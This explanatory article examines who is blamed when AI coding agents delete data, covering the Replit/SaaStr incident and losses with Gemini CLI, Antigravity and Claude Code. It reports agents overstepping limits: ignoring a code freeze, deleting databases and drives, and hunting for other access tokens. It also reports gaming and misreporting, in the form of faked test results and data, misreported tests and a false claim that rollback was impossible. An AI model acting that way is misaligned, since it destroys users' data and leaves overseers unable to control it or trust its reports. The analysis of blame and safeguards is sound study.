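# Who Was Blamed When AI Coding and Computer-Use Agents Deleted Data

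## What a destructive action is and who can be blamed for it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or call online services without a person typing each step. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and other people use them to sort email or organize files. An agent that can create a file can usually delete one too. A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. The first widely known case was in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Public collections of AI incidents have recorded more since. Users, vendors and commentators have disagreed about who was at fault, partly because many people and companies contribute to a single command.

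### From a request to a command

The model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. A user who types "fix the login page" doesn't choose the commands and may never look at most of them.

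A command that erases a database goes through this loop in the same form as one that lists a folder, so something outside the model has to treat them differently. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce their own limits.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about Anthropic's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might delete something the user didn't want deleted. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. In one example of overeagerness from the company's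 internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

### Where the permissions come from

An agent mostly works with borrowed permissions, so one that runs under a user's account can generally do what that account can do. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. They point out that by default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can reach every local file, credential and service. They kept their own agents on separate virtual machines.

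Access tokens extend this reach to other companies' computers. A token is a secret string that proves to a service that a request is authorised. Its scope is the set of actions it permits. Developers often save tokens in configuration files so that scripts can run unattended, and an agent that can read those files can read the tokens. In another episode from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. A service that receives a valid token usually can't tell whether a person or an agent sent it.

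The remaining safeguard is the approval prompt, a question on the screen before a command runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). People tire of the prompts and can switch them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. When prompts appear, users approve 97% of them. In August 2026, the company changed the default on several plans so that a second model checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

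An agent may therefore be able to do much more than anyone asked of it. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) of the firm Bluebear Security call what an agent can do its effective authority and what it was asked to do its mandate. They describe three developers who ran agents with approvals off, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a table of data, against production systems. Both tables turned out to be temporary ones that the developers meant to rebuild, and nobody lost anything. But no control would have stopped the same command against a table that mattered. The underlying records are confidential. The authors offer the episode as an illustration and make no claim about how common such set-ups are.

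### Why the backups can go too

Software teams normally try out changes in a development environment, which they keep separate from the production environment that customers use. A production database holds the live data that a running service depends on. The separation works only if the credentials are separate too, because a delete command run from a development session with a production token can delete live data.

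Backups have a similar weakness. A copy stored almost anywhere protects against a failed disk, but it protects against deletion only if the account that deletes the original can't also delete the copy. Some hosts store a database's snapshots as part of the database, so one command removes both. Soft delete, which hides data for a set period before erasing it, gives people time to notice the deletion. A host may provide that delay on its website, or require the user to type the database's name there, yet carry out the same deletion immediately when the request comes from a program.

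Suppose Ines works for a small company that runs online bookings for veterinary clinics. The hosting bill has gone up, so she asks a coding agent to delete the old test databases. She switched off the approval prompts that morning. The agent finds three databases with "test" in their names and one called "bookings-old". That one is live, because the company had moved to a newer database, hit a fault, moved back and never changed the name. The agent includes it in the deletion. The command uses a token saved on Ines's laptop, which a colleague created for routine updates but which permits every operation on the account. The host accepts the token and erases the database along with its daily snapshots, so the newest remaining copy is four months old.

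### Who can be blamed

| Party | In the example | Its part in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ines | Worded the request loosely and switched off the prompts |
| User's employer | The booking company | Left a misleading name, a broad token and no recent separate backup |
| Tool vendor | The company selling the agent | Decided what the agent may run without asking |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Shaped how the model handles vague requests |
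| Infrastructure provider | The host | Stored snapshots with the database and erased both at once |
| Agent | The model and its surrounding program | Produced and issued the command |

One company may fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Outsiders can also be involved. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a person who did not own the agent persuaded it to wipe its owner's local email setup to protect a secret, though the email survived on the provider's server. They list the outsider, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers and the model's provider as possibly at fault, but leave the question open.

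People arguing in public tend to settle on one of three explanations. In the user-negligence account, the user is at fault for granting too much access, approving actions without reading them or keeping no separate backup. If that is right, users need to change their habits. Ines's company should narrow its tokens' permissions and copy its data elsewhere, and the product can stay as it is. In the vendor-design account, the vendor is at fault because the product made the destructive action possible or easy. The remedy would then be to change the product, for example by blocking production deletions. People apply the same reasoning to hosts that erase data without delay.

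In the agent-at-fault account, the AI itself is the wrongdoer, described in words such as "went rogue" or "panicked". With this account, it is much less clear what anyone should fix. The developer could retrain the model, but then the complaint is about the developer's product. If the account is taken literally, the culprit can't refund a customer or change the scope of a token.

All three can fit the same loss, and each of them fits Ines's fairly well.

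### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" for the lost bookings can mean several things. Nearly everyone in the table was causally responsible, including the colleague who created the token, because their acts or omissions made a difference. Blame requires more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response to something of negative normative significance about a person or their behaviour. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face some other legal consequence, and it depends on statutes and the contract the customer accepted. A host might behave badly but owe nothing because its terms cap the damages, or owe compensation for a fault that nobody holds against it.

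Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, drop the word "responsibility" for this reason, calling it "hopelessly equivocal". They propose instead a path model of blame, in which people work through a series of questions in order, quickly or slowly, before they blame someone. People first ask whether an event violated a norm, then whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If somebody did, they ask whether it was intentional. If it was, they consider the reasons, and a good reason removes most of the blame. If it wasn't, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent the event and whether the person had the capacity to, meaning they could both foresee it and stop it. They blame the person only if the answer to both is yes.

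Experiments by Guglielmo and Malle support the order. Participants read about bad events and could ask for more information. They asked mainly about causes first, then intentions, then reasons. When an event was unintended, they often asked whether it was preventable, though they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In another version, participants were offered pieces of information, and the pattern held even when they had two seconds to accept or refuse each one. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories in which the obligation is obvious. Spellman's published reply, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that judgments of blame and of cause influence each other, through thoughts about what might have happened otherwise. Someone who already thinks Ines is careless may come to see her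 as more of a cause.

In Ines's case, a norm was clearly violated, and the most immediate cause was the agent's command. Under the path model, however, only a morally eligible agent can be blamed, meaning one to whom the norm applies and who can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its behaviour. People disagree about whether a language model meets that standard, and Shapira and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does. If it doesn't, observers look for someone else to blame. Malle and colleagues give the example of a dog that bites a child in a park, where people quickly look for the owner.

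Nobody intended to lose live bookings, so blame depends on obligation and capacity. Ines had an obligation to take care of her employer's data, but her capacity to do so is more doubtful than it looks. She could have left the prompts on, but in a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers working with a coding agent each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer guarding her own company's data might well do better. Even so, leaving the prompts on would have protected Ines less than the user-negligence account assumes.

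Her employer is in a weaker position, since it could easily have renamed the database, narrowed the token and kept a recent copy elsewhere. The vendor and the host plainly had the capacity to add a block or a delay, but they are likely to contest the obligation to do so. A host can argue that customers pay it to carry out authorised commands. Foresight is harder for a vendor to deny. Companies that keep logs of overeager deletions know that such mistakes happen, even though no vendor could have predicted the specific mistake with "bookings-old". Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which leaves part of the obligation with people whom its own study found to be poor at reviewing.

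### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody involved had enough control to deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes this argument about learning machines in general. Matthias holds that people must have control over a machine's actions to be responsible for them. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. He argues that this rule fails for machines that learn, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the passenger only pressed a button. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be responsible for them.

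Matthias's argument only partly fits coding agents. It relies on machines that keep learning while they operate, but in the loop Bolin describes, the prompt grows during a session and the model stays the same. His other point, that nobody can read a neural network's knowledge off its internal numbers, applies better. No programmer at the vendor wrote a rule that "old" means disposable, or could have found one and removed it. But the token's scope and the location of the snapshots were ordinary settings that people chose and could have inspected. If there is a responsibility gap here, it covers the choice of command but not most of what made the command so damaging. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. A later handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, goes further, arguing that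 autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

### The moral crumple zone

People usually assign blame before long, whatever philosophers say about responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) found that after accidents with automated systems, people often blame the nearest human, who had only limited control. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

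Elish's main cases are the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, the operators shut off pumps that should have kept running, and newspapers reported human error, but the control room gave the operators no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots in a confusing emergency. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems. American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish saw the same pattern of blame beginning after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver faced possible criminal charges, although the software had misclassified the pedestrian and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled.

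The human operator isn't always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain, and the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to software. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. A database deletion seems to meet that condition when the person who typed the request announces it on social media. Elish writes about perceived blame, not legal liability, but she warns that perceived blame can affect liability because people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

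Ines is a less clear case than the pilots because she switched off the approval prompts herself and her company chose the token and the backups, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island did not design their control room. The comparison would be close if she had approved the deletion as her sixtieth prompt of the day. People who use coding agents often help design the set-up they operate. How fair it is to blame them depends on how much of that set-up they chose and whether they could have known what it allowed.

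## Replit and SaaStr, July 2025: the vendor accepts fault

Jason Lemkin lost a database in a set-up that he mostly hadn't chosen. He is an investor who runs SaaStr, an online community and events business for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build an app by "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and having an AI write it. He used Replit, a website that supplies the coding agent, database and hosting together. Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools to people with no coding skills, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

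A Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, described the app as a front end for a database of business contacts. On day seven, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr's blog that he was aiming for a commercial-grade app, built entirely inside Replit without a developer, and put his chances at 50/50. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in usage charges on top of a $25 monthly plan. He expected to spend about $8,000 a month and said he wasn't even mad about it.

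### Nine days in July

Lemkin posted about the project on X as he went, and most accounts of the incident rely on his posts and screenshots. The technology site The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a post on a security firm's blog, puts his posts in order.

Lemkin began on 10 July. By the 12th he was spending about 80% of his time clicking through the app to look for bugs. On the 13th he noticed that the agent had added invented people to the database and was overwriting it without asking him. He found more made-up data on the 14th, and on the 15th he started isolating each day's changes to protect what was working. On the 16th the agent wrote in the chat that it had faked test results with fixed values, and described itself as "lazy and deceptive".

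On July 17, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of code). He had the agent write an apology to Replit's team. He said the letter left out the worst facts, in a post quoted in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025).

By this point he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also had standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

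Lemkin worked into the early hours of 18 July and found the database empty. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had seen what looked like an empty database, had "panicked", and had run "npm run db:push" without permission. The missing records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When he asked the agent to rate the severity out of 100, it answered 95. It also told him a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

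That was false. The rollback worked, and Lemkin had his data back within about a day. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post about the recovery, dated 18 July, but The Register dates it to 19 July.

He resumed work on the 19th, with less enthusiasm. On the 20th he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

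### What the press mixed up

Rebholz dates the first people the agent invented to 13 July, five days before the deletion. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also puts them at day four, along with a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. This order of events doesn't support the many reports that the agent invented about 4,000 people to hide the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes fabricated user data as part of a cover-up, as does *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

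The figure of 4,000 invented people comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register lists those records among the agent's "other errors", separately from the deletion. None of these accounts dates them, so the agent could have created them after the deletion, but they look like more of what it had been doing all week. Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding the deletion, but his evidence didn't involve the invented people. It was that the agent had falsely claimed that the unit tests passed, and that he caught the problem only when a batch process failed.

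Sources differ on what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr's later analysis describes them as instructions to respect the code freeze. In the video, Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capitals "not to do this", and The Register quotes him just after mentioning the fictional people. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) takes the same remark to be about unwanted changes to the code. Lemkin clearly gave repeated, emphatic instructions that the agent didn't follow, but it is less clear that all eleven were orders not to touch the database.

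Reports also disagree about whether Lemkin lost any data permanently. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* describes his work as irrevocably deleted, and the OECD entry, whose text is AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss". Both are wrong about the contact records. Lemkin said at the time that the rollback had worked, and Replit later confirmed the restoration, according to SFist. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery.

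Lemkin may have lost some recent work, since a rollback discards everything after the saved point. Heise online reports that the incident cost him around 100 hours, but SaaStr and Rebholz both say he had spent roughly 100 hours on the whole project, so the figure probably doesn't measure what the deletion destroyed. Heise online adds that Lemkin called the app a demo, although the data in it was real.

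### One database and a freeze that nothing enforced

Replit apps at the time had one database each, so the agent wrote and tested code against the same records that the published app used. When Replit launched separate databases on 21 July, its announcement, as excerpted in PulseAugur's *Replit AI*, began by acknowledging that apps had until then kept development and live customer data together. A single database was easier for beginners because they didn't have to carry changes from one copy to another. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by Replit's engineers, gives this simplicity as the benefit of the early design. However, any database mistake made during development also affected the published app.

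The command in the agent's account fits this explanation. A script named "db:push" usually changes a database's tables to match their definitions in the code, and it can delete data that no longer fits. Developers routinely run such scripts on test data. But this does not explain the agent's claim that the database had looked empty before it ran the command. Either the agent misread the database or something earlier had emptied it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data but did not identify the command in his statement.

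The freeze failed for a different reason. Lemkin could type it into the chat, and it could be repeated in replit.md, but in both places it was only text for the model to read. The program that carried out the model's commands had no setting for a freeze. A model usually follows such an instruction, and may be more likely to follow it the more often it appears, but typing it in capitals doesn't make the program enforce it. Lemkin concluded that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible.

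The false claim about rollback also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A model can give a confident answer about a feature even without the documentation. Replit called the claim a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Lemkin called it a lie, and many headlines did too.

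The shared database probably also explains why the recovery was so easy. According to Replit's quick-start documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reversed database changes and affected the "entire development environment". The live records were in the development database, so the rollback restored them too.

### Masad's admission

Masad replied publicly on 20 July. He wrote that Replit's agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, as soon as he saw the post. He thanked Lemkin for his feedback and promised a refund and a postmortem on what had gone wrong.

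Here the vendor itself gave the vendor-design account. Masad named a fault in the platform and announced changes to it. He could have pointed out that Lemkin had put real data in an experimental app, or that the rollback feature was documented. He could also have blamed the agent, whose messages were full of self-accusation.

Admitting fault cost Replit little money. Lemkin already had his records back, and although the refund's size isn't public, his reported charges were in the hundreds of dollars. Replit was selling itself on safety, and the post about the deletion had almost 2.5 million views, according to Athrappully, so arguing with a well-known customer about his habits would have been bad publicity. These circumstances don't make Masad's account of the fault less accurate, but they make the case a weak guide to what a vendor will concede when the data is gone or the damages are large.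 A post on X also doesn't settle what Replit owed under its terms of service.

The postmortem is hard to find. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) covers seven posts on Replit's blog that month and describes none of them as a postmortem. The closest, from 29 July, mentions Lemkin's loss by name but mainly lists new safety features. Masad also gave Fast Company an interview about the incident. Replit may have finished an investigation later, or shared one with Lemkin privately. Without the postmortem, the public account of the deletion depends heavily on screenshots of the agent's explanations, and a statement such as "I panicked" is doubtful evidence of a cause.

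### Lemkin and his critics

Lemkin's first posts blamed the agent and the company almost interchangeably. He wrote that "Replit" had gone rogue, lied and ignored his orders, and that he would never trust it again. He asked how anyone could use such a tool in production. Within a day or so he was more specific, saying that a platform must separate its preview, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and production environments. He noted that Replit had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and could afford better guardrails.

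On 22 July Lemkin shifted some of the responsibility to users. AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design", he wrote, and anyone using one needs to understand fully what data it can touch. SaaStr went a little further in a later analysis. In a passage on the shared database, it asked "Our fault?" and answered that the team never thought the preview and development databases would be the same one. This is at most a partial admission, because the team admitted only to not knowing something a professional developer might have known, and Replit was selling to people who weren't professional developers. Lemkin also told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data.

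Some commentators were much harder on Lemkin. The Stack suggested that he was gullible, or possibly trolling for attention, and that he hadn't read the manual. It also questioned whether a hastily built pet project should be called "production". The criticism about the manual is fair with regard to the recovery, because Lemkin would have spent less time believing his data was gone if he had read the quick-start page. But the passage The Stack quotes explains rollback and does not warn about a shared database, so reading it would not have prevented the deletion.

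A better argument against Lemkin comes from his own posts. He knew by 13 July that the agent was overwriting the database without permission, and he went on using real contacts for five more days. In Malle and colleagues' path model, he could foresee a loss of this kind. He was less able to prevent it, because Replit gave him no second database to work in, but he could have exported a copy of the records or tested with dummy ones. His alarm on the 18th suggests he had no separate copy at hand.

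Readers' comments under Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* are similarly divided. One reader saw the story as a lesson in keeping backups, especially for anyone who trusts an AI blindly. Another asked why the AI had access to a production database, and why AI companies add obvious guardrails only after something has gone wrong. A third objected to the word "panic" and thought people should call such things bugs.

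Richard Bird, the chief security officer of Singulr AI, blamed Replit more harshly than Masad did. He told CPO Magazine that it was "unconscionable" to add separate databases long after 30 million users had signed up, and that Replit could not present this as the fix for a previously unknown problem. The speed of the fix partly supports him. The new databases reached users on the Monday after the deletion, and a company is unlikely to design and build such a system in one weekend. Replit had probably been working on it already, which would mean it knew about the risk but was also addressing it.

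Other experts thought the problem went beyond Replit. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that unreliability was an issue "across all models and companies that provide agent tools". Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester said organizations should never depend on AI guardrails alone. None of these critics singled out Anthropic, although its Claude models were producing the agent's commands. The model had repeatedly failed to follow a plain instruction, which was grounds for complaint against Anthropic. Perhaps people saw less reason to complain because Replit had chosen the model, written the surrounding program and put its own name on the agent.

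After the accidents that Elish studied, the public tended to blame the nearest human. In this case some people blamed Lemkin, but Replit accepted fault two days after the first post. Lemkin had a large audience and a record of his instructions, which many users don't have.

### What Replit changed

Replit announced four main changes in July 2025. The most important was to separate development databases from production ones, with the agent working on the development database by default. This began as a beta for new apps, and Replit would migrate existing apps automatically later. Replit also improved its checkpoints and one-click restores, which had existed before the incident. It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation to make it less likely to invent limits on recovery. Finally, it promised a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risk to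 the code. Replit (2025) listed this as "Plan mode" in its release notes of 5 September.

Lemkin called the first announcement "mega improvements". In its analysis, SaaStr was also favourable and credited the database separation with removing the main danger. But it objected that a planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". Users can talk to the agent safely in that mode, but the protection ends when they let it build again. SaaStr asked for deployment controls that an agent can't bypass and a log of everything the agent does. It described the lack of a code freeze as a problem with all vibe-coding platforms.

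By late 2026, Replit's protection of live data was much stronger than a typed instruction. According to its current documentation, every app has two databases, and the agent cannot modify the production one. The agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. Users can edit production records by hand after switching editing on. If someone deletes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days, during which its support staff can restore it.

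The agent's mistakes can still reach live data when the user publishes the app. If the agent has deleted a column or table in the development database, Replit makes the same change in production. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live system and waits for approval. Anthropic's study of approval prompts found that people are poor at refusing dangerous requests in the middle of a session. They may do better with an occasional warning when they publish, but preventing the deletion still depends on them.

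Replit did not shut down the last of its shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Under Replit's earlier system, when users copied, or "forked", an app, the copy connected to the original's database, so two apps and their published versions could share one set of records.

Separating the development and production databases has made recovery a little more complicated. According to Replit's instructions, rollbacks leave the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but they have to restore the production database separately, to a chosen point in time. Someone who repeated Lemkin's rollback today would get the code back and not the live records. But with the databases separated, the agent could not have deleted those records directly.

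Replit has changed its planning mode more than its databases. An earlier version of the documentation, *Plan mode*, describes a switch that let users ask questions without modifying the project's code or data. According to the current version, *Plan vs build mode*, planning no longer needs a separate mode. Users ask for a plan in plain language, and they are again advised to tell the agent explicitly in the chat if they don't want it to carry out the plan. If the agent didn't follow that instruction, it could damage the app under development, but it would not have access to the live database.

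Lemkin kept using Replit, although Tom's Hardware had reported that he wouldn't trust it with further projects. On 22 July he posted that he was carrying on despite being "not even a fan" of the company. He had tried a competitor the day before. He said he already knew Replit and didn't expect the alternatives to be much better. In a later SaaStr post, he wrote that he hadn't been able to finish his first vibe-coding project, partly because he had picked such a complex product, but that he could now finish whatever he started. According to SaaStr's *Vibe coding* page, he went on to build more than twelve apps and gave a talk at Replit about 125 days of vibe coding. Replit also published a customer story about him, in which it reported seven apps in production in three months.

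## Files deleted on personal computers: Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Claude Code

Replit could return Lemkin's records because it hosted them. When an agent deletes files from someone's own computer, the vendor usually has no copy to restore and may know little about the loss beyond what the user sends. In three of the best-known cases, which involved Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code, most of the evidence comes from the user.

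### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that works in the terminal, the window where people type commands to a computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing it with Claude Code on 21 July 2025, three days after Lemkin found his database empty. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) recounts Gupta's analysis of what went wrong.

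Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was working inside, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent started moving files as if the new folder existed.

If the destination in a Windows move command is an existing folder, the file goes into that folder and keeps its name. If nothing with that name exists, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose the missing folder was called "archive" and the files were a.txt, b.txt and c.txt. The first command renames a.txt to "archive". The second renames b.txt to "archive", overwriting the contents of a.txt. The third renames c.txt to "archive", overwriting the contents of b.txt and leaving one file with the contents of c.txt.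 By Gupta's account, his files overwrote each other in this way until only the last remained.

Gupta's main criticism was that the agent never checked that the new folder existed, which would have taken one more command. Either the program around the model didn't pass on the failure or the model misread it. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a commenter had seen coding tools that didn't report to the model whether a terminal command had failed. Which part was at fault here hardly affects who is to blame, because Google made both.

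The agent gave Gupta a different explanation. It told him that the files had gone to an unknown location and that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* thought this explanation made no sense. Gupta's reconstruction is more convincing because it explains why one file survived.

This loss is better documented than most. Gupta filed a bug report on Gemini CLI's public GitHub page and attached what he described as a transcript of the full session. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, links to both in *Incident 1178*, but calls the transcript "purported" and lists only one news report. Neither the database nor WinBuzzer mentions a reply from Google.

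Gupta blamed the product for the loss and wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude, an AI that wouldn't accidentally delete his files. Several people on Hacker News told him that Claude deletes files too. One had asked it to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole file. They advised him to keep backups and run agents where they can't reach anything important. A harsher commenter in the other thread wrote that "publicly blaming tools is not a good look" and that it would count against Gupta in a job application.

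That is a strange standard to apply to a product manager trying out a new tool. Gupta hadn't asked the agent to delete anything. If it had shown him each command for approval, he would have seen one that created a folder and several that moved files, and even an experienced programmer might have approved them. The mistake was the agent's, although Gupta could have made it harmless by keeping a second copy of the files.

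### Antigravity, November 2025

Antigravity is a Google program for writing software with agents. Google advertised it to hobbyists as well as professional developers, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, was using it to build an app that would let him rate photos and sort them into folders by rating.

On 27 November 2025 he needed to restart the app's server, which meant first clearing its cache, a store of temporary files. Windows Central reports that he asked the agent to do this. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the database's *Incident 1433*. "rmdir" removes a folder, "/s" includes everything inside it, and "/q" skips the confirmation prompt. The command should have ended with the path to the project's cache folder, but it ended with the top level of the D drive, so it deleted everything on the drive.

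Press reports attribute this to a path-parsing error, but that explanation comes from the agent's own reading of its logs. The agent also told Tassos that the files had skipped the Recycle Bin because of the "/q" option. Techlomedia's *Google's Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* gives a better reason. The agent deleted the files through the terminal, which bypassed the soft delete that Windows provides for files people remove by hand. Tassos tried the recovery program Recuva, but Fudzilla reports that it recovered none of his images, videos or other media.

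Tassos had been running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands, install packages and change files without asking. Reddit users quoted by Slashdot criticised him for this. He accepted part of the blame, writing on Reddit that responsibility was shared between the user who trusted the tool and the company that built it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. He also warned others against using Turbo mode.

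He posted a video with his written account. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, but that statement does not confirm the cause or extent of the loss. The database does not include the outcome of the investigation.

Other people have described similar losses on Google's developer forum. *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Antigravity wiped a C drive holding decades of family photographs and financial records. In *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, a user wrote that this had happened to him twice, about two months apart. He said the first deletion destroyed the recovery phrases for his cryptocurrency savings. Recovery software gave him 500,000 unnamed files, and he gave up looking. Each is one person's unconfirmed account. If the second is accurate, that user is easier to criticise than Tassos, because he already knew what the product could do when the second deletion happened.

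### Claude Code, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project, software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which retells a TechRadar article, he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of his eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the test copy meant to keep the live files safe.

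Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed account of the cause. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led into the live project. A safe script would have removed the junctions without opening them, but by the developer's analysis, this one followed them and erased the files they led to. The script logged 55,550 deletions, and only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror.

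The script also damaged the project's .git folder, where Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, keeps a project's history. Git's list of thousands of file names survived, but the files' contents were gone. The developer admitted he had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. People on Reddit suggested recovery programs and the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps, but none of the reports mentions him recovering anything. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

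The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so he had little chance of stopping it.

The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. A bot that summarises the forum's discussions reported that commenters unanimously blamed him for ignoring basic development practice. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is subtitled "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", using a slang abbreviation for taking a foolish risk and suffering for it. An earlier TechRadar article, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, described the agent as "going rogue on your own files".

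Neither description fits very well. The agent was doing its assigned job and misjudged what its script would delete, which is the "honest mistake" in Anthropic's list of reasons for unwanted deletions. The developer had taken some care by working on copies and telling the agent to leave the originals alone. His critics are right about the backup, since programmers routinely send their projects to a remote repository, and doing so would have saved most of his. But the missing backup explains why he couldn't undo the deletion, while the Reddit verdict treats it as the cause.

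Neither InternetUA nor Antipov says who put the junctions in the mirror. If the developer did, he had built a test copy that linked directly to the live files, and his part in the loss was larger than if an earlier agent session had added them.

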